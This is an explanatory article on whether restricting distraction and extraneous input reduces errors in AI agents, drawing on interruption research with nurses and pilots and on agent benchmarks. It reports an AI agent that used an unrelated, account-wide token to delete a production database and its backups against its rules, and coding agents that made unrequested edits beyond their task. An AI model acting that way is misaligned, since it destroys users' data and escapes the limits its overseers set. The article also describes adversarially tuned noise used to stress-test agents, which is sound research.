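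Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* reports Crane's account. The agent was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It found an access token unrelated to its task and used it to delete the volume in nine seconds. The volume held the live data and the latest backups, and the newest backup elsewhere was three months old. *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (Farrant, 2026) reports an outage of more than 30 hours. Railway later recovered the data.

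The agent had been given written rules. *AI agents behaving badly*, from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, quotes one that begins "NEVER run destructive/irreversible git commands", with an exception only for explicit user requests. Gizmodo's *Claude-powered agent apparently deletes company database, debases itself further in confession* mentions another, worded with an expletive, that the agent must never guess. The agent deleted the volume through Railway's programming interface rather than through git, a program for tracking changes to code, so it broke the purpose of the git rule but arguably not its wording. When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had violated every principle it was given. Live Science cautions that a model generates such a statement from patterns in its training data and the conversation, without truly understanding the consequences of its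 actions. We therefore can't tell from the statement whether the rule was too narrow or whether other text in the context outweighed it.

A phase-limited rule would probably not have helped. The agent was doing routine work on a test system, so nobody would have declared a critical phase. The phase became critical when the agent chose to delete the volume, and a check attached to deletion would have applied then without anyone having to declare it. Advocates of restriction can reply that the token was extraneous input, and that an agent confined to the files for its task would never have found it. That is a good argument for restricting what the agent can read throughout the task, but not for a rule that applies only during critical phases.

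Permissions offer the most direct protection. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) describes the token as long-lived and valid for the whole account. If the token had worked only in the staging environment, the deletion of production data would have failed. But permissions can't block an action that the task requires. The migration agent needs permission to switch the website to the new table, and that permission also lets it switch too early.

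Confirmation can cover some of these cases. Crane complained that Railway's interface had no step such as typing "DELETE" to confirm. Such a step makes people stop and think, but an agent can type the word as easily as it can send the command. The request has to go to a person, through a channel where the agent can't answer it. The harness also has to enforce the confirmation step in its own code, where compaction can't remove it. Yue had told her agent to ask first, but that instruction was lost when the agent's context was compacted. People may still approve requests without reading them, as Willison fears they will with CaMeL.

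Railway chose a delay instead. Abdelwahab explains on the company's blog that people who deleted something through the dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but the API carried out any authenticated deletion immediately, as automated scripts expected. Railway has since given API deletions the same 48 hours. Scripts can run as before, and nobody has to approve anything in advance. This kind of delay doesn't help with an email that has already reached its recipient.

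Open input does little for oversight, however, when an agent acts too quickly for anyone to intervene. According to ICAEW, Crane was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data and could do nothing. *'I broke something'* (Fadilpašić, September 2026) reports that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. A user has little chance of typing a correction in that time, so the value of open input for oversight depends on how long the critical phase lasts.

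In independent verification, a second model checks the agent's claim before the system accepts it. The read-only auditor in LongHorizon-Harness does this, and if the harness detects a change during the audit, it does not count the result as proof of completion. Ma and colleagues report that, with the model Qwen 3.7-Plus, the full system raised the pass rate from 51.8% to 80.7% on WeaveBench, a set of tasks that mix screen work with typed commands, and from 2.8% to 8.3% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests desktop work. These gains come from the full system, not the auditor alone. The auditor also inspects the system only after the executor has acted, which is too late to prevent a deletion. Before an irreversible step, a verifier would have to examine the proposed call and find out what the volume contains and whether anyone asked to delete it.

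Supporters of restriction can point out that this kind of checking also relies on restricting inputs, since the auditor and Cognition's reviewer both start with a fresh context.

They can also argue that the agent's own error rate still matters when its work is checked. Let *p*₀ again be the error rate with unrestricted input and *p*₁ the rate with restricted input, and suppose that a check catches a share *c* of the errors in both cases. Errors then get through in *p*₀(1 − *c*) of runs without the restriction and *p*₁(1 − *c*) with it. If *p*₀ is 4%, *p*₁ is 2% and the check catches 90% of errors, these shares are 0.4% and 0.2%. The restriction still halves the errors that get through, but it prevents only 2 per thousand runs, compared with 20 if there were no check. Even that small benefit could disappear if the restriction makes the remaining errors harder to catch. For example, if the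 harness holds back a warning that the agent is about to delete the wrong database, a verifier that doesn't receive the warning may approve the deletion.

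## Does restricting distraction reduce errors among people?

No one appears to have measured *p*₀ and *p*₁ for agents, but researchers have made similar comparisons with people, mostly nurses giving medicines. Psychologists have also worked out in some detail how interruptions lead to errors. Their account helps show which of the human results might apply to a language model.

### How an interruption costs people their place

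Suppose a nurse is connecting a drip when a colleague asks her a question. Altmann and Trafton (2002), in *Memory for goals*, treat her intention to finish the drip as an ordinary memory that competes with others. A person acts on whichever goal is most active in memory at that moment. A goal gains activation each time the person brings it to mind, and loses activation as it ages:

*m* = ln(*n* / √*T*)

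Here *m* is the goal's activation, *n* is the number of times the person has brought it to mind, and *T* is the time in seconds since it was formed. Altmann and Trafton assume that a person can bring a goal to mind about ten times a second. If the nurse concentrates on the drip for one second, *n* is 10, *T* is 1 and *m* is 2.3. If she then spends nine seconds on her colleague's question, *T* rises to 10 and *m* falls to 1.15. A goal she has just spent a second on, such as fetching something for the colleague, has an activation of 2.3, so she acts on that goal instead of returning to the drip.

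Activation also fluctuates at random, so an old goal is sometimes more active than a newer one. Altmann and Trafton call this competition from old goals mental clutter. To get back to the drip, the nurse needs a cue that raises that goal's activation again, such as the sight of the unconnected tube. The cue works only if she thought of it together with the goal before she turned away.

The theory suggests that a brief warning before an interruption should help, because people can use it to fix the goal and a cue in memory. In Trafton (2003), participants given eight seconds' warning resumed their task more quickly than those given none, although the unwarned group got faster with practice. Hodgetts and Jones (2006) found that people took longer to recover a goal when they had left it for longer, and longer still after a complex interruption. Both results concern speed, but resuming at the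 wrong step does more harm than resuming slowly.

In *Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought*, Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick (2014) measured the errors 300 students made while repeating seven steps in an order given by the word UNRAVEL. Each step required a choice about a letter and a digit on the screen. At U, the student had to say whether a character was underlined or in italics, and at R, whether one was red or yellow. Every display could be used for any of the seven steps, so the students had to remember which came next. About once every six steps, a box appeared and the student had to type a few characters into it before carrying on.

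When interrupted, 200 of the students had to type four characters, which took 4.4 seconds on average. On the first step afterwards, they did the wrong step 5.8% of the time, compared with 1.8% on the next few steps. The other 100 typed two letters, which took 2.8 seconds, and their rates were 4.3% and 2.0%. By the second step after an interruption, both groups' error rates had returned to normal.

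The students lost track of which step was next, but they were no more likely to make a mistake within a step, such as answering "italic" for an underlined character. They also resumed with little or no delay, so a supervisor watching them might not have noticed anything wrong. After the longer interruptions, they were more likely to repeat the step they had just done than to skip one.

Fading can't fully explain these errors, because the shorter interruptions took no longer than an ordinary step. Altmann and colleagues suggest that attention to the current step keeps the next one ready in memory, and that an interruption stops this. Among students given the longer interruption, the effect did not differ measurably between the half who typed letters that doubled as answers in the main task and the half who typed digits.

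Interruptions don't harm performance on every task. In *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process*, people interrupted while gathering information made choices that were no worse overall, possibly because that task depends less on keeping one's place in a fixed order. Altmann and colleagues also cite experiments in which interruptions reduced errors, for instance by countering the loss of alertness during long, monotonous work. This gives some support to the objector who told the FAA that conversation can keep pilots alert.

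### What aviation can tell us

Airlines have followed the sterile cockpit rule for 45 years, but there is little direct evidence of how many errors it has prevented. Incident reports, like the 475 the FAA cited in 1981, can't give an error rate, because a crew that chats during the descent and lands safely has no reason to file a report.

In *The Multitasking Myth* (2009), Loukopoulos, Dismukes and Barshi describe routine airline flights they observed from the cockpit. The pilots could rarely follow the sequence in their manuals, because radio calls, ground staff and late changes of plan kept interrupting them. Most of these interruptions were part of the job, so a ban on idle talk would not have removed them.

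A before-and-after comparison would be hard to interpret. The rule applied to all US airlines at once, so there was no control group, and airlines were introducing ground-proximity alarms and crew resource management training in the same period. Any of these changes could explain a fall in accidents after 1981. Sloane, Donkin and colleagues (2023), in *Managing Interruptions to Improve Diagnostic Decision-Making*, call the rule "so successful in aviation" that other fields adopted it, but they give no figures.

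### Interrupted medication rounds

The evidence from hospitals is better because observers can watch a nurse give hundreds of doses and check each one against the prescription. *Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Woods and colleagues, 2010) reports on 98 nurses observed this way on six wards at two teaching hospitals in Sydney.

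Medical Xpress' *Interruptions associated with medication errors by nurses* (2010) reports that nurses were interrupted during 53.1% of medication administrations. The rate of clinical errors was 25.3% without interruptions and 38.9% with three, while the rate of failures to follow procedure rose from 69.6% to 84.6%. The estimated risk of a major error was 2.3% without interruptions and 4.7% with four.

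These figures show that errors and interruptions occur together, but the interruptions may not have caused all the extra errors. A nurse looking after a very sick patient may face both more questions and more complicated prescriptions. A summary from Macquarie University describes interruptions as an independent source of error at the two hospitals, but they were clearly only one of several, because nurses made about three clinical errors in every ten administrations even when nobody interrupted them.

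To test whether reducing interruptions reduces errors, a hospital has to reduce interruptions on some wards, leave others alone and count the errors on both. A trial that Westbrook and others published in 2017 compared interruptions in this way but did not measure medication errors. Nurses on some wards wore a "do not interrupt" vest as part of a package of measures. *Effectiveness of a ‘do not interrupt’ vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) reports that the interruption rate fell from 56% to 38% on those wards and from 59% to 57% on the others.

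In a larger trial, Berdot and colleagues randomly assigned 29 units in four French hospitals, with 178 nurses, to use vests or carry on as usual. The vests were blue and reflective, with a request on the back not to interrupt, and posters asked patients and relatives to wait unless they urgently needed a nurse. Observers followed the nurses on their rounds. Pharmacists who didn't know which units had vests then looked for errors by comparing the prescriptions with the observers' records.

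The nurses made errors with 7.09% of doses in the vest units and 6.23% in the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The vest units had started with the lower error rate, 4.94% against 6.44%, so a higher starting rate doesn't explain the result.

The vests did not reduce interruptions either. In the vest units, the share of doses with an interruption rose from 13.4% to 15.0%, while in the other units it fell from 23.8% to 20.8%. Most of the nurses observed in the vest units wore their vests, but more than a quarter of the 29 who answered a survey thought the vest led to more interruptions. The trial is therefore good evidence against relying on a vest, but weak evidence about whether stopping interruptions would reduce errors.

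During the trial period, nurses in the two groups combined made an error with 76 of 1,099 interrupted doses (6.9%) and 322 of 4,927 uninterrupted doses (6.5%). This is a much smaller difference than in Sydney. The two studies may have counted different things as errors, since Berdot and colleagues left out doses given at the wrong time.

Sloane and colleagues cite a more encouraging study by Verweij and colleagues, which compared the same hospital before and after it introduced vests and found 75% fewer interruptions and 66% fewer medication errors. Berdot and colleagues point out that the most frequent errors in that study were missing identity checks, wrong times and wrong reporting, none of which the French trial counted. A campaign for safer medication rounds may well remind nurses to check a patient's identity, whether or not it reduces interruptions.

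### Changing the work instead of the noise

Another approach is to accept that interruptions will happen and make the task easier to resume. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, Prakash, Koczmara and colleagues (2014) tested this in a mock chemotherapy unit in Toronto, with actors playing patients, relatives and colleagues. In the first round, 18 nurses did seven tasks both with and without interruptions. The researchers then redesigned the work with help from nurses, and 19 nurses did the tasks with the new equipment and the same interruptions.

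The redesign included several changes:

- A transparent booth gave nurses a quiet place to check medicines while still letting them see their patients.
- The ordering software required a check of each item and displayed which checks were still outstanding.
- For slow injections by hand, a timer showed the remaining time as a shrinking block of color.
- Signs on the pumps reminded nurses to check the settings, clamps and tubes.
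- Nurses spoke the settings aloud as they entered them.

The table gives the share of nurses who made an error in each task.

| Task | No interruptions | Interruptions | Interruptions, redesigned work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check the drug's name | 17% | 33% | 21% |
| Check the dose | 22% | 22% | 5% |
| Check the volume in a syringe | 50% | 89% | 58% |
| Check the volume set on a portable pump | 56% | 94% | 58% |
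| Check the patient's identity | 39% | 33% | 32% |
| Inject a drug by hand at the right speed | 44% | 89% | 32% |
| Program a pump and start it | 0% | 39% | 5% |

Interruptions clearly increased errors in four tasks (both volume checks, the injection and the pump programming), and the redesign clearly reduced errors in the same four. Prakash and colleagues found no reliable effect of interruptions or the redesign in the other three tasks, but with so few nurses, they could have missed a moderate one.

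For the injection, the nurse had to push the drug in over a set number of minutes while people talked to her, and an interruption could make her lose track of the time. With the timer, she didn't have to keep track herself. The error rate with the timer and interruptions was lower than the rate without either, which suggests that nurses had trouble judging the time even when nobody disturbed them.

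The result needs some caution because the second group had half an hour of training with the new methods, including practice at handling interruptions, and the first group had none. The researchers also tested several changes together in everything except the identity check and the injection, so they could not say which of those changes helped. Speaking aloud was the only change to the identity check, and it had no measurable effect. Prakash and colleagues suspect that people do such routine checks without thinking, and that software should take over more of the checking.

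Treloar, Herath and colleagues (2025), in *A Simple Solution for a Complex Problem*, introduced a "sterile cockpit", named after aviation's rule, for surgical ward rounds at an Australian hospital. The team leader announced when it began and ended for each patient. In between, the rule forbade side conversations and allowed interruptions only for medical emergencies. The team also assigned roles beforehand. At the end, the leader was supposed to invite nurses and others to add information and have the note-taker read the plan back.

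Treloar and colleagues recorded 71 ordinary visits to patients and 70 under the new rules. Side conversations fell from an average of 1.5 per visit to 0.4, and interruptions from 0.4 to 0.2. The notes correctly recorded 77.9% of the major points discussed, up from 63.6%. But note-takers wrote down 15 major points incorrectly in each group. Since the researchers classed each point as correct, incorrect or missing, the improvement must have come mainly from fewer omissions.

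Reading the plan back is a likely reason for the improvement. The note-taker repeated the plan in 91% of visits under the new rules, up from about 1% before, so the team could add anything missing. Less noise may also have helped, but the study can't separate the two effects. The researchers also didn't assign visits at random. They recorded the ordinary rounds first and the new ones later, often with different doctors in charge. The study is a promising test of the new rules as a whole, but the ban on distraction was only one of them.

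### Why fewer interruptions may not mean fewer errors

Judging by the Sydney figures, a hospital can expect little from a partial reduction in interruptions. If the share of interrupted doses falls from 56% to 38%, as in Westbrook's later trial, the overall error rate falls from 32.9% to 30.5%, a relative reduction of about 7%. This estimate assumes that interruptions caused the whole difference between the rates, and that every interrupted dose carried the 38.9% risk seen with three interruptions, while every other dose carried a 25.3% risk. Both assumptions probably overstate the vest's benefit. Berdot and colleagues designed their trial to detect a 45% reduction, so it could easily have missed one of about 7% even if the vests had worked.

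Even with no interruptions, the rate in this example would still be 25.3%, because most of the errors have other causes. A nurse may misread a label or lack training. The Michigan experiment also gives reason to expect limited gains. Interruptions there increased only one kind of error, losing one's place, so removing them would do little for someone who mainly has trouble carrying out individual steps.

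The effect of a restriction also depends on which interruptions it removes. If a rule prevents nine pointless questions and one remark that the patient is allergic to the drug, there are ten fewer interruptions, but the patient may be worse off. This would count as a success in a study that measured only the number of interruptions. For example, Sloane and colleagues report that a marked "no interruption zone" in an intensive care unit reduced interruptions by 40.9%, but that figure doesn't show what the interruptions were about.

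### The cost of silence

If a rule bans unnecessary interruptions, someone outside the cockpit has to decide which ones are necessary. In 1990s research on communication between pilots and cabin crew, Chute and Wiener found that flight attendants were often unsure whether a problem justified calling the cockpit during the restricted period. Attendants have a reason to stay silent about a small oddity, since a call about something trivial may bring a rebuke and silence usually has no consequences for them. They may also lack the technical knowledge to tell a small oddity from a serious fault.

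An accident in Canada shows the danger of not telling pilots about a hazard. On 10 March 1989, Air Ontario Flight 1363 took off from Dryden, Ontario, with snow and ice on its wings and crashed just beyond the runway. Of the 69 people aboard, 24 died. A flight attendant had seen the snow on the wings and was worried, but she did not tell the pilots because she believed they wouldn't welcome the comment from cabin crew. Two airline pilots traveling as passengers had also noticed the snow and said nothing to the crew.

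The people who stayed silent at Dryden assumed that the pilots knew what they were doing and would not want advice. That assumption seems to have been a bigger reason for their silence than the sterile cockpit rule. But a formal ban on unnecessary talk can strengthen the assumption, especially if nobody explains which messages people should still pass on.

Hospitals have seen signs of the same problem. Berdot and colleagues cite a study by Palese and others in which patients said the vests discouraged them from contacting nurses about urgent matters. According to Sloane and colleagues, vests were abandoned in several hospital studies over concern that they suggested nobody should "bother" the nurses. At another hospital they describe, staff instead phoned about emergencies, sent a message about anything that needed an answer within an hour and marked the rest for a reply within the day. This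 reduced interruptions without blocking any messages, but senders still had to judge the urgency. When nobody can tell which calls are urgent, Sloane and colleagues think the safe course is to treat them all as urgent.

Treloar's team combined its ban on side conversations with an invitation to speak. Nurses attended 68.5% of visits under the new rules, up from 45%, but the leader invited questions from them in only 42% of the visits they attended. The team apparently found it easier to stop side conversations than to make a habit of inviting questions.

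### What carries over to a language model

Altmann and Trafton contrast human memory, in which old items fade gradually, with computer memory, in which they can disappear at once. An agent's context differs from both. As long as the harness keeps a sentence in the context, the model receives it word for word, whether it is ten seconds or three hours old, so the *T* in Altmann and Trafton's equation has no counterpart. If the user's holiday question halts the database migration for ten minutes, the wait itself does not weaken the record of the last batch. Anthropic warns that a very long context may reduce the model's precision, but that effect depends on the amount of text, not the time elapsed.

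The idea of clutter applies better to agents. People's old goals fade, which sometimes keeps those goals from interfering with new ones. But a plan that an agent has dropped stays as legible in its context as the current plan unless the harness edits the history.

An agent can also lose its place, even though its context may contain a record of every step. Suppose the migration agent has copied 40 batches, and batch 37 failed the first time and had to run again. The context now holds 41 results and perhaps no statement that batch 41 comes next. If the model counts the results instead of reading the latest batch number, it will skip batch 41. If it treats the old failure message as current, it may copy batch 37 again. The Michigan students also made skipping and repeating errors, but they made them because they could not look back at what they had done, while the agent has the record and misreads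 it. Compaction can bring an agent closer to the students' position if the summary leaves out the number of the last completed batch.

The content of an interruption probably matters more for a model than it did for the students. For them, typing digits was about as disruptive as typing letters from the main task, because turning away from the task was enough to cause errors. A model has no attention to turn away between steps, and an interruption can affect it only through the text that enters the context and what the agent does in response. A question about office hours might have no effect, while "that table's finished, isn't it?" could lead the agent to stop too early. The human studies are a reason to test brief and apparently harmless interruptions on agents, but we can't use the error rates of students or nurses to predict those of agents.

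Some of the arguments for and against restricting distraction among people don't apply to AI agents. An agent doesn't get bored, so it doesn't need conversation to stay alert, and a harness doesn't withhold messages out of deference, as a crew member might with a captain. But a developer deciding which messages to hold back faces the same difficulty in judging urgency as the flight attendants Chute and Wiener studied.

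The timer may be the most useful thing to borrow from the hospitals. It helped nurses by keeping a value they would otherwise have had to remember. A harness can do the same for an agent by storing carried state, meaning any value that has to stay correct from step to step. In the migration, ordinary software could record each batch as it finishes and put the next batch's number at the end of the context before every step. The copying tool could also refuse any out-of-order batch, which would catch the error even if the model misread the number.

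## Does extraneous input cause errors in agents?

In 2023, Shi and colleagues added an irrelevant sentence to simple arithmetic problems and found that language models solved far fewer of them. A model might, for example, subtract a neighbor's rent from someone else's bank balance. Newer models seem to cope better with distractions over a few steps, but small losses can build up. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 edit files with and without several unneeded documents in its context. The unneeded documents lowered its score by 0.4 points after two edits and 6.3 points after 20. An agent may take hundreds of steps, so an effect too small to notice in a single answer could still matter.

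### Noise designed to do harm

In *AgentNoiseBench* (2026), Wang, Chen and colleagues ran 24 models as agents, with and without disturbances in their input. The tasks included serving airline and shop customers, arranging deliveries, and answering questions that require facts from several documents. From logs of real conversations, the team picked out ten common disturbances, or kinds of "noise", five in what users write and five in what tools return. One of their examples is a passenger who asks how many suitcases her reservation allows:

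- **User noise:** She may phrase the question vaguely, say she thinks the answer is either one or three, ask the same thing twice, add questions about meals and aisle seats, or ask whether she can get away with an extra bag.
- **Tool noise:** The reservation system may fail to respond, leave out part of the record, return a false record with three bags instead of one, add a remark that passengers on similar routes often bring extra bags for free, or pad the record with time stamps and log numbers.

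A language model writes the noise. To make it as disruptive as possible, Wang and colleagues tuned that model's instructions against a strong reference agent, such as OpenAI's o3:

*θ*\* = arg max *L*(*A*, *G*(*x*; *θ*)), where *G*(*x*; *θ*) must leave the task solvable

Here *x* is a user message or tool result, *G* is the model that rewrites it, *θ* is the set of instructions given to *G*, and *L* is the resulting drop in reference agent *A*'s performance. The team then used the most harmful instructions, *θ*\*, for all 24 models. A noisy task may be harder than the original but must still have a correct solution, so that a failure counts against the agent. A false baggage record presumably meets this condition only if the agent can find the true figure some other way.

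The noise lowered accuracy by 20.8% on average. Judging by each model's scores, this is a relative drop, not a drop in percentage points. GPT-5.2 completed 81% of the tasks in a customer-service benchmark without noise, 72% with user noise and 61% with tool noise. On a benchmark of delivery and in-store tasks, its score fell from 53% to 45% with either kind of noise. On the factual questions, where the team added only tool noise, it fell from 49% to 37%. Even with tool noise, GPT-5.2 completed more customer-service tasks than the older GPT-4.1 did without noise (56%).

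These drops include the effects of failed tool calls and contradictory instructions, which are relevant to the task rather than extraneous. Wang and colleagues found that failed calls did more harm than any other kind of tool noise, and that contradictory instructions did more harm than any other kind of user noise. They also found that padded tool results did much less harm. The table shows the share of tasks that GPT-5.2 completed with each kind of tool noise.

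| Task | No noise | Padded result | Misleading remark | Missing data | False data | Failed call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 79.2% | 66.7% | 60.4% | 68.8% | 78.7% | 66.7% |
| Retail | 73.2% | 66.7% | 54.5% | 40.8% | 49.9% | 34.8% |
| Delivery | 62.1% | 60.2% | 59.4% | 56.3% | 48.6% | 28.7% |
| In-store | 65.0% | 65.0% | 49.0% | 42.0% | 57.0% | 54.0% |

In the retail, delivery and in-store tasks, padding lowered GPT-5.2's score by at most 6.5 percentage points, while failed calls lowered it by between 11 and 38. In the airline tasks, however, padding lowered the score as much as failed calls did.

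In the detailed figures for the in-store tasks, all 16 models score exactly the same with padded tool results as with clean ones. In the airline tasks, 15 of the 16 score exactly the same with padded tool results as with repetitive user messages. This many exact matches are very unlikely to occur by chance, so the tables may contain errors, and small differences between kinds of noise deserve little weight.

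Topic drift, as when the passenger asks about meals and aisle seats, is the kind of noise closest to side conversation. It lowered GPT-5.2's score by about 10 points on the airline and retail tasks and by 7 on the in-store tasks, but the score was 2 points higher on the delivery tasks. This is some evidence that off-task talk can harm a fairly recent agent's performance. But because the team tuned the noise to cause failures, the figures are closer to a worst case than to everyday conditions.

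Wang and colleagues also found that models that reason at length before acting often mistook noise for a meaningful clue and built a plausible but wrong argument around it. In most settings, these models lost a larger share of their score than models that answer directly, although they usually started from a higher one. The team suspects that the reasoning models were trained on data with the noise already filtered out. Zhou and colleagues tried to close this gap between training and use by training on altered tasks, with mixed results.

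### Old comments in Google's code

Some of the extraneous input that agents encounter is accidental. In *Agent Distraction*, Saccone and Garikapati (2026) studied millions of sessions in which coding agents read files for Google's engineers. Programmers often leave TODO comments that cite a bug report by number, and a comment may stay in the file long after the bug is fixed. The number makes it possible to check automatically whether the agent acted on the comment, whether the developer had asked it to, and whether the bug was still open.

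Agents came across such comments in 13% of the sessions. They acted on the comment in 6% of encounters, for instance by looking up the bug, and ignored it in the rest. In 83% of the sessions where the agent acted, the developer hadn't asked about that bug. This works out to roughly one unprompted detour in every 150 file-reading sessions.

About 41% of the unprompted detours concerned bugs that were already fixed or that the company had decided not to fix, and 57% concerned bugs that were still open. In 61% of the open-bug cases the agent only looked for information, but in the other 39% it edited code. In one example, an agent working on one bug noticed a TODO, searched for background and changed the ModelDownloaderV1 component. The developer objected, and the agent conceded that it had gone beyond its task. Unrequested edits are probably the most serious kind of detour, and by the same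 rough arithmetic they occurred in about one session in 700.

Sessions with an unprompted detour had 70% more steps, used 77% more tokens and kept the developer waiting 105% longer. Saccone and Garikapati got these figures from a fixed-effects regression, which in effect compares each developer's sessions with that developer's other sessions, so the result doesn't merely reflect that some people set longer tasks than others. The regression also adjusts for the complexity of the code, the type of task, the class of model, the number of files the agent read, the length of the first request and the step at which the comment appeared. The margins of error allow for the fact that sessions by the same developer tend to resemble each other.

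Part of the difference may still be due to unusually hard bugs, which may lead an agent both to take many steps and to follow up every comment it sees. Adjusting for the type of task won't fully account for that. Adjusting for the number of files could also understate the effect of detours, because a detour makes the agent read more files. Either way, detours are rare enough that they add few steps in total. If one session in 150 takes 70% more steps, the company's agents take about half a percent more steps overall.

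All these figures measure extra work, not mistakes. An agent that looks up an old bug and then returns to its task has wasted some time, but the developer may get the same code. Saccone and Garikapati warn that an outdated comment can lead an agent to wrong decisions, but they don't give a rate for this, and they describe the detours in their own examples as trivial or minor. The same behavior could do more harm in a critical phase. If the agent in the database migration followed a TODO and edited the copying script halfway through, it could leave the customer records split between two formats.

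Google dealt with the problem by removing outdated comments from its code. Agents searched the company's codebases for comments about bugs with the status "fixed" or "obsolete". Because a comment can still be useful after its bug is closed, the agents also checked the history of the bug and the file, sometimes going back several years, and proposed a deletion only when they could confirm that the comment had no further use. In six months they removed thousands of comments, and human reviewers accepted more than 95% of the proposed changes. Saccone and Garikapati don't say whether detours have become less common since.

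A clean-up like this applies in every phase of a task, because no agent that later reads the file will see the comment. It also shows that confirming a piece of text is extraneous can take a lot of work. A harness that is about to start a migration can't research years of history for each comment in the script.

### How added text breaks a count

Serval (2026) measured errors directly in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, 400 records to process one at a time. Each record contained a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to reply with the number of records so far, the code in capital letters, the sum of the two numbers and a copy of the string. If the code had appeared before, it had to give only the count and report a duplicate. Its earlier answers, including the wrong ones, stayed in the context.

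Every step is easy by itself. The count is state carried from one record to the next, while the capital letters and the sum are local work that depends only on the current record. Serval scored the count, the local work and the detection of duplicates separately, then tested the effect of putting a block of text before every record. The blocks didn't accumulate, because only the record and the model's answer went into the history.

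| Text before each record | Runs with a counting error | Error rate in local work |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 20 | 0.77% |
| Irrelevant prose and made-up codes | 20 of 20 | 0.58% |
| List of the codes already seen | 20 of 20 | 0.57% |
| The rules of the task | 6 of 8 | 0.69% |

Without added text, the model made no counting errors in 8,000 steps. With the block of irrelevant text added, it lost count in all 20 runs and rarely recovered, so 63% of its answers gave the wrong number. When Serval repeated both conditions on another computer, counting errors again occurred in all 20 runs with the added text and in none without it. The added text had no clear effect on local work, though he can't rule out a moderate increase in errors there. The effect on the count was far larger.

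The Michigan students likewise lost their place without getting worse at the individual steps, though probably for a different reason.

These results are evidence against a rule that would block only irrelevant text. The list of earlier codes was useful, since with it the model made only about a quarter as many errors with duplicates. But the model also lost count much sooner, typically at step 18, compared with step 114 with the irrelevant block. Repeating the rules was no safer. Besides miscounting, the model made a mistake about duplicates within the first 25 steps in all eight of those runs.

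To test whether relevance mattered, Serval replaced the list with one of the same form and length whose codes never appeared in the records. Over 200 steps, the model lost count in 19 of 20 runs with each list. The comparison wasn't precise enough to show that the two lists are equally harmful, but it gives no sign that relevant text is safer. Serval withdrew a claim, made in a draft of the paper, that the content of the blocks caused the errors.

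He then raised the count in one of the model's earlier answers by ten, partway through each of 20 runs. In every run, the model continued from the false count. When he put a short reminder of the true count before each later record, the model returned to the correct count within two steps in every run. The model seems to continue from the latest count in its context without checking it against the records.

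His final experiment combined the irrelevant block with several kinds of reminder, over 200 steps:

| Text before the records | Runs with a counting error | Answers with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant block only | 15 of 20 | 37% |
| Irrelevant block and neutral text as long as the reminder | 19 of 20 | 43% |
| Irrelevant block and one reminder, after the first error | 15 of 20 | 21% |
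| Irrelevant block and a reminder at every step from the second | 0 of 20 | 0% |

The neutral text shows that the repeated reminder didn't work merely by adding a few words before the record. Its wording ("last valid counter") may have helped, as well as the number itself. A single reminder was unreliable. In five of the 15 runs that needed one, the model never returned to the true count, and in four others it recovered and later lost count again. It often continued from its own wrong answers, which were still in the context.

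In Serval's experiment, the reminder came from software that already knew the true count. That is often hard to arrange, but it would be easy in the database migration, so the result supports having software restate the next batch's number before every step. The result also suggests that a developer can protect carried state without withholding anything from the agent.

The experiment used a single small model in a compressed version, with its reasoning mode switched off. The task was artificial, and the added text came before every record, whereas a user might ask an off-task question once in an afternoon. Adding one to a count is also simpler than most of what an agent has to track. Serval didn't test the added text on larger models. Without it, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 made no counting errors, but the 32-billion-parameter version made one error in each of two runs out of 20, so size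 alone doesn't guarantee a correct count.

### Is the harm due to irrelevance or length?

Extraneous text makes the context longer, and the added length may cause errors even if the content doesn't distract the model. This affects how a restriction should be designed, because if length is the problem, shortening the useful text would also help, and a short off-task remark would be almost harmless.

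Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the two causes in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*. They took short problems, such as multiple-choice questions and coding exercises, split each into the information needed to solve it and the question, and put filler between the two parts. To check that the model could still find the information, they separately asked it to recite both parts word for word. With 30,000 tokens of filler from Paul Graham's essays, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B recited both parts correctly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy on those problems was 24.2% lower than without the filler.

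The essays could have distracted the model, so the team replaced them with blank spaces, and performance still fell. Finally, they masked the filler so that the model's attention skipped it completely and no content could distract it. Llama computed its answer from the same text as in the short version, but with a large gap in the middle. With a gap of 30,000 tokens, its accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding three numbers from a list, from 86.1% to 66.5% on arithmetic word problems, and from 57.3% to 7.3% on coding exercises. Du and colleagues link the effect to a bias in how training covers different positions in a text.

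Performance fell less in larger models. With 30,000 blank spaces, OpenAI's GPT-4o lost 7 points on the word problems and between 0 and 3.1 on the other tasks. Google's Gemini 2.0 gained 6.2 points on the word problems and did slightly worse on two other tasks. The figures for Anthropic's Claude are hard to trust because the paper's table lists identical results for two different tasks. The experiment shows that length alone can hurt performance, but all these models are now old, so it probably overstates the harm to a current agent.

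Prompt length does not explain Serval's results well. At step 100, his irrelevant block made the prompt only about 14% longer. The list of earlier codes made it about 7% longer, yet the count broke sooner with the list.

DELEGATE-52, a benchmark that Laban and colleagues built at Microsoft, tests newer models on longer work. It contains documents from 52 fields and pairs of edits that should cancel out. For example, a model splits an accounting ledger into one file per category and then merges the files again. A perfect model would restore the original, so any difference from it counts as damage. Software for each field compares the content, so 200 g and 0.2 kg of butter count as equal, while 800 g counts as an error. Ten such pairs make 20 edits.

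By default, the model also receives 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractor files, which are on the same subject but irrelevant to the edit. For example, the ledger comes with a chart of accounts and an expense policy. To measure the effect of these files, Laban and colleagues repeated the test on four models without them. The scores measure how much of the original document remained intact.

| Model | 2 edits, with distractors | 2 edits, without | 20 edits, with distractors | 20 edits, without |
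|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 94.7% | 71.5% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.7% | 93.4% | 66.1% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 90.8% | 94.1% | 60.5% | 67.0% |
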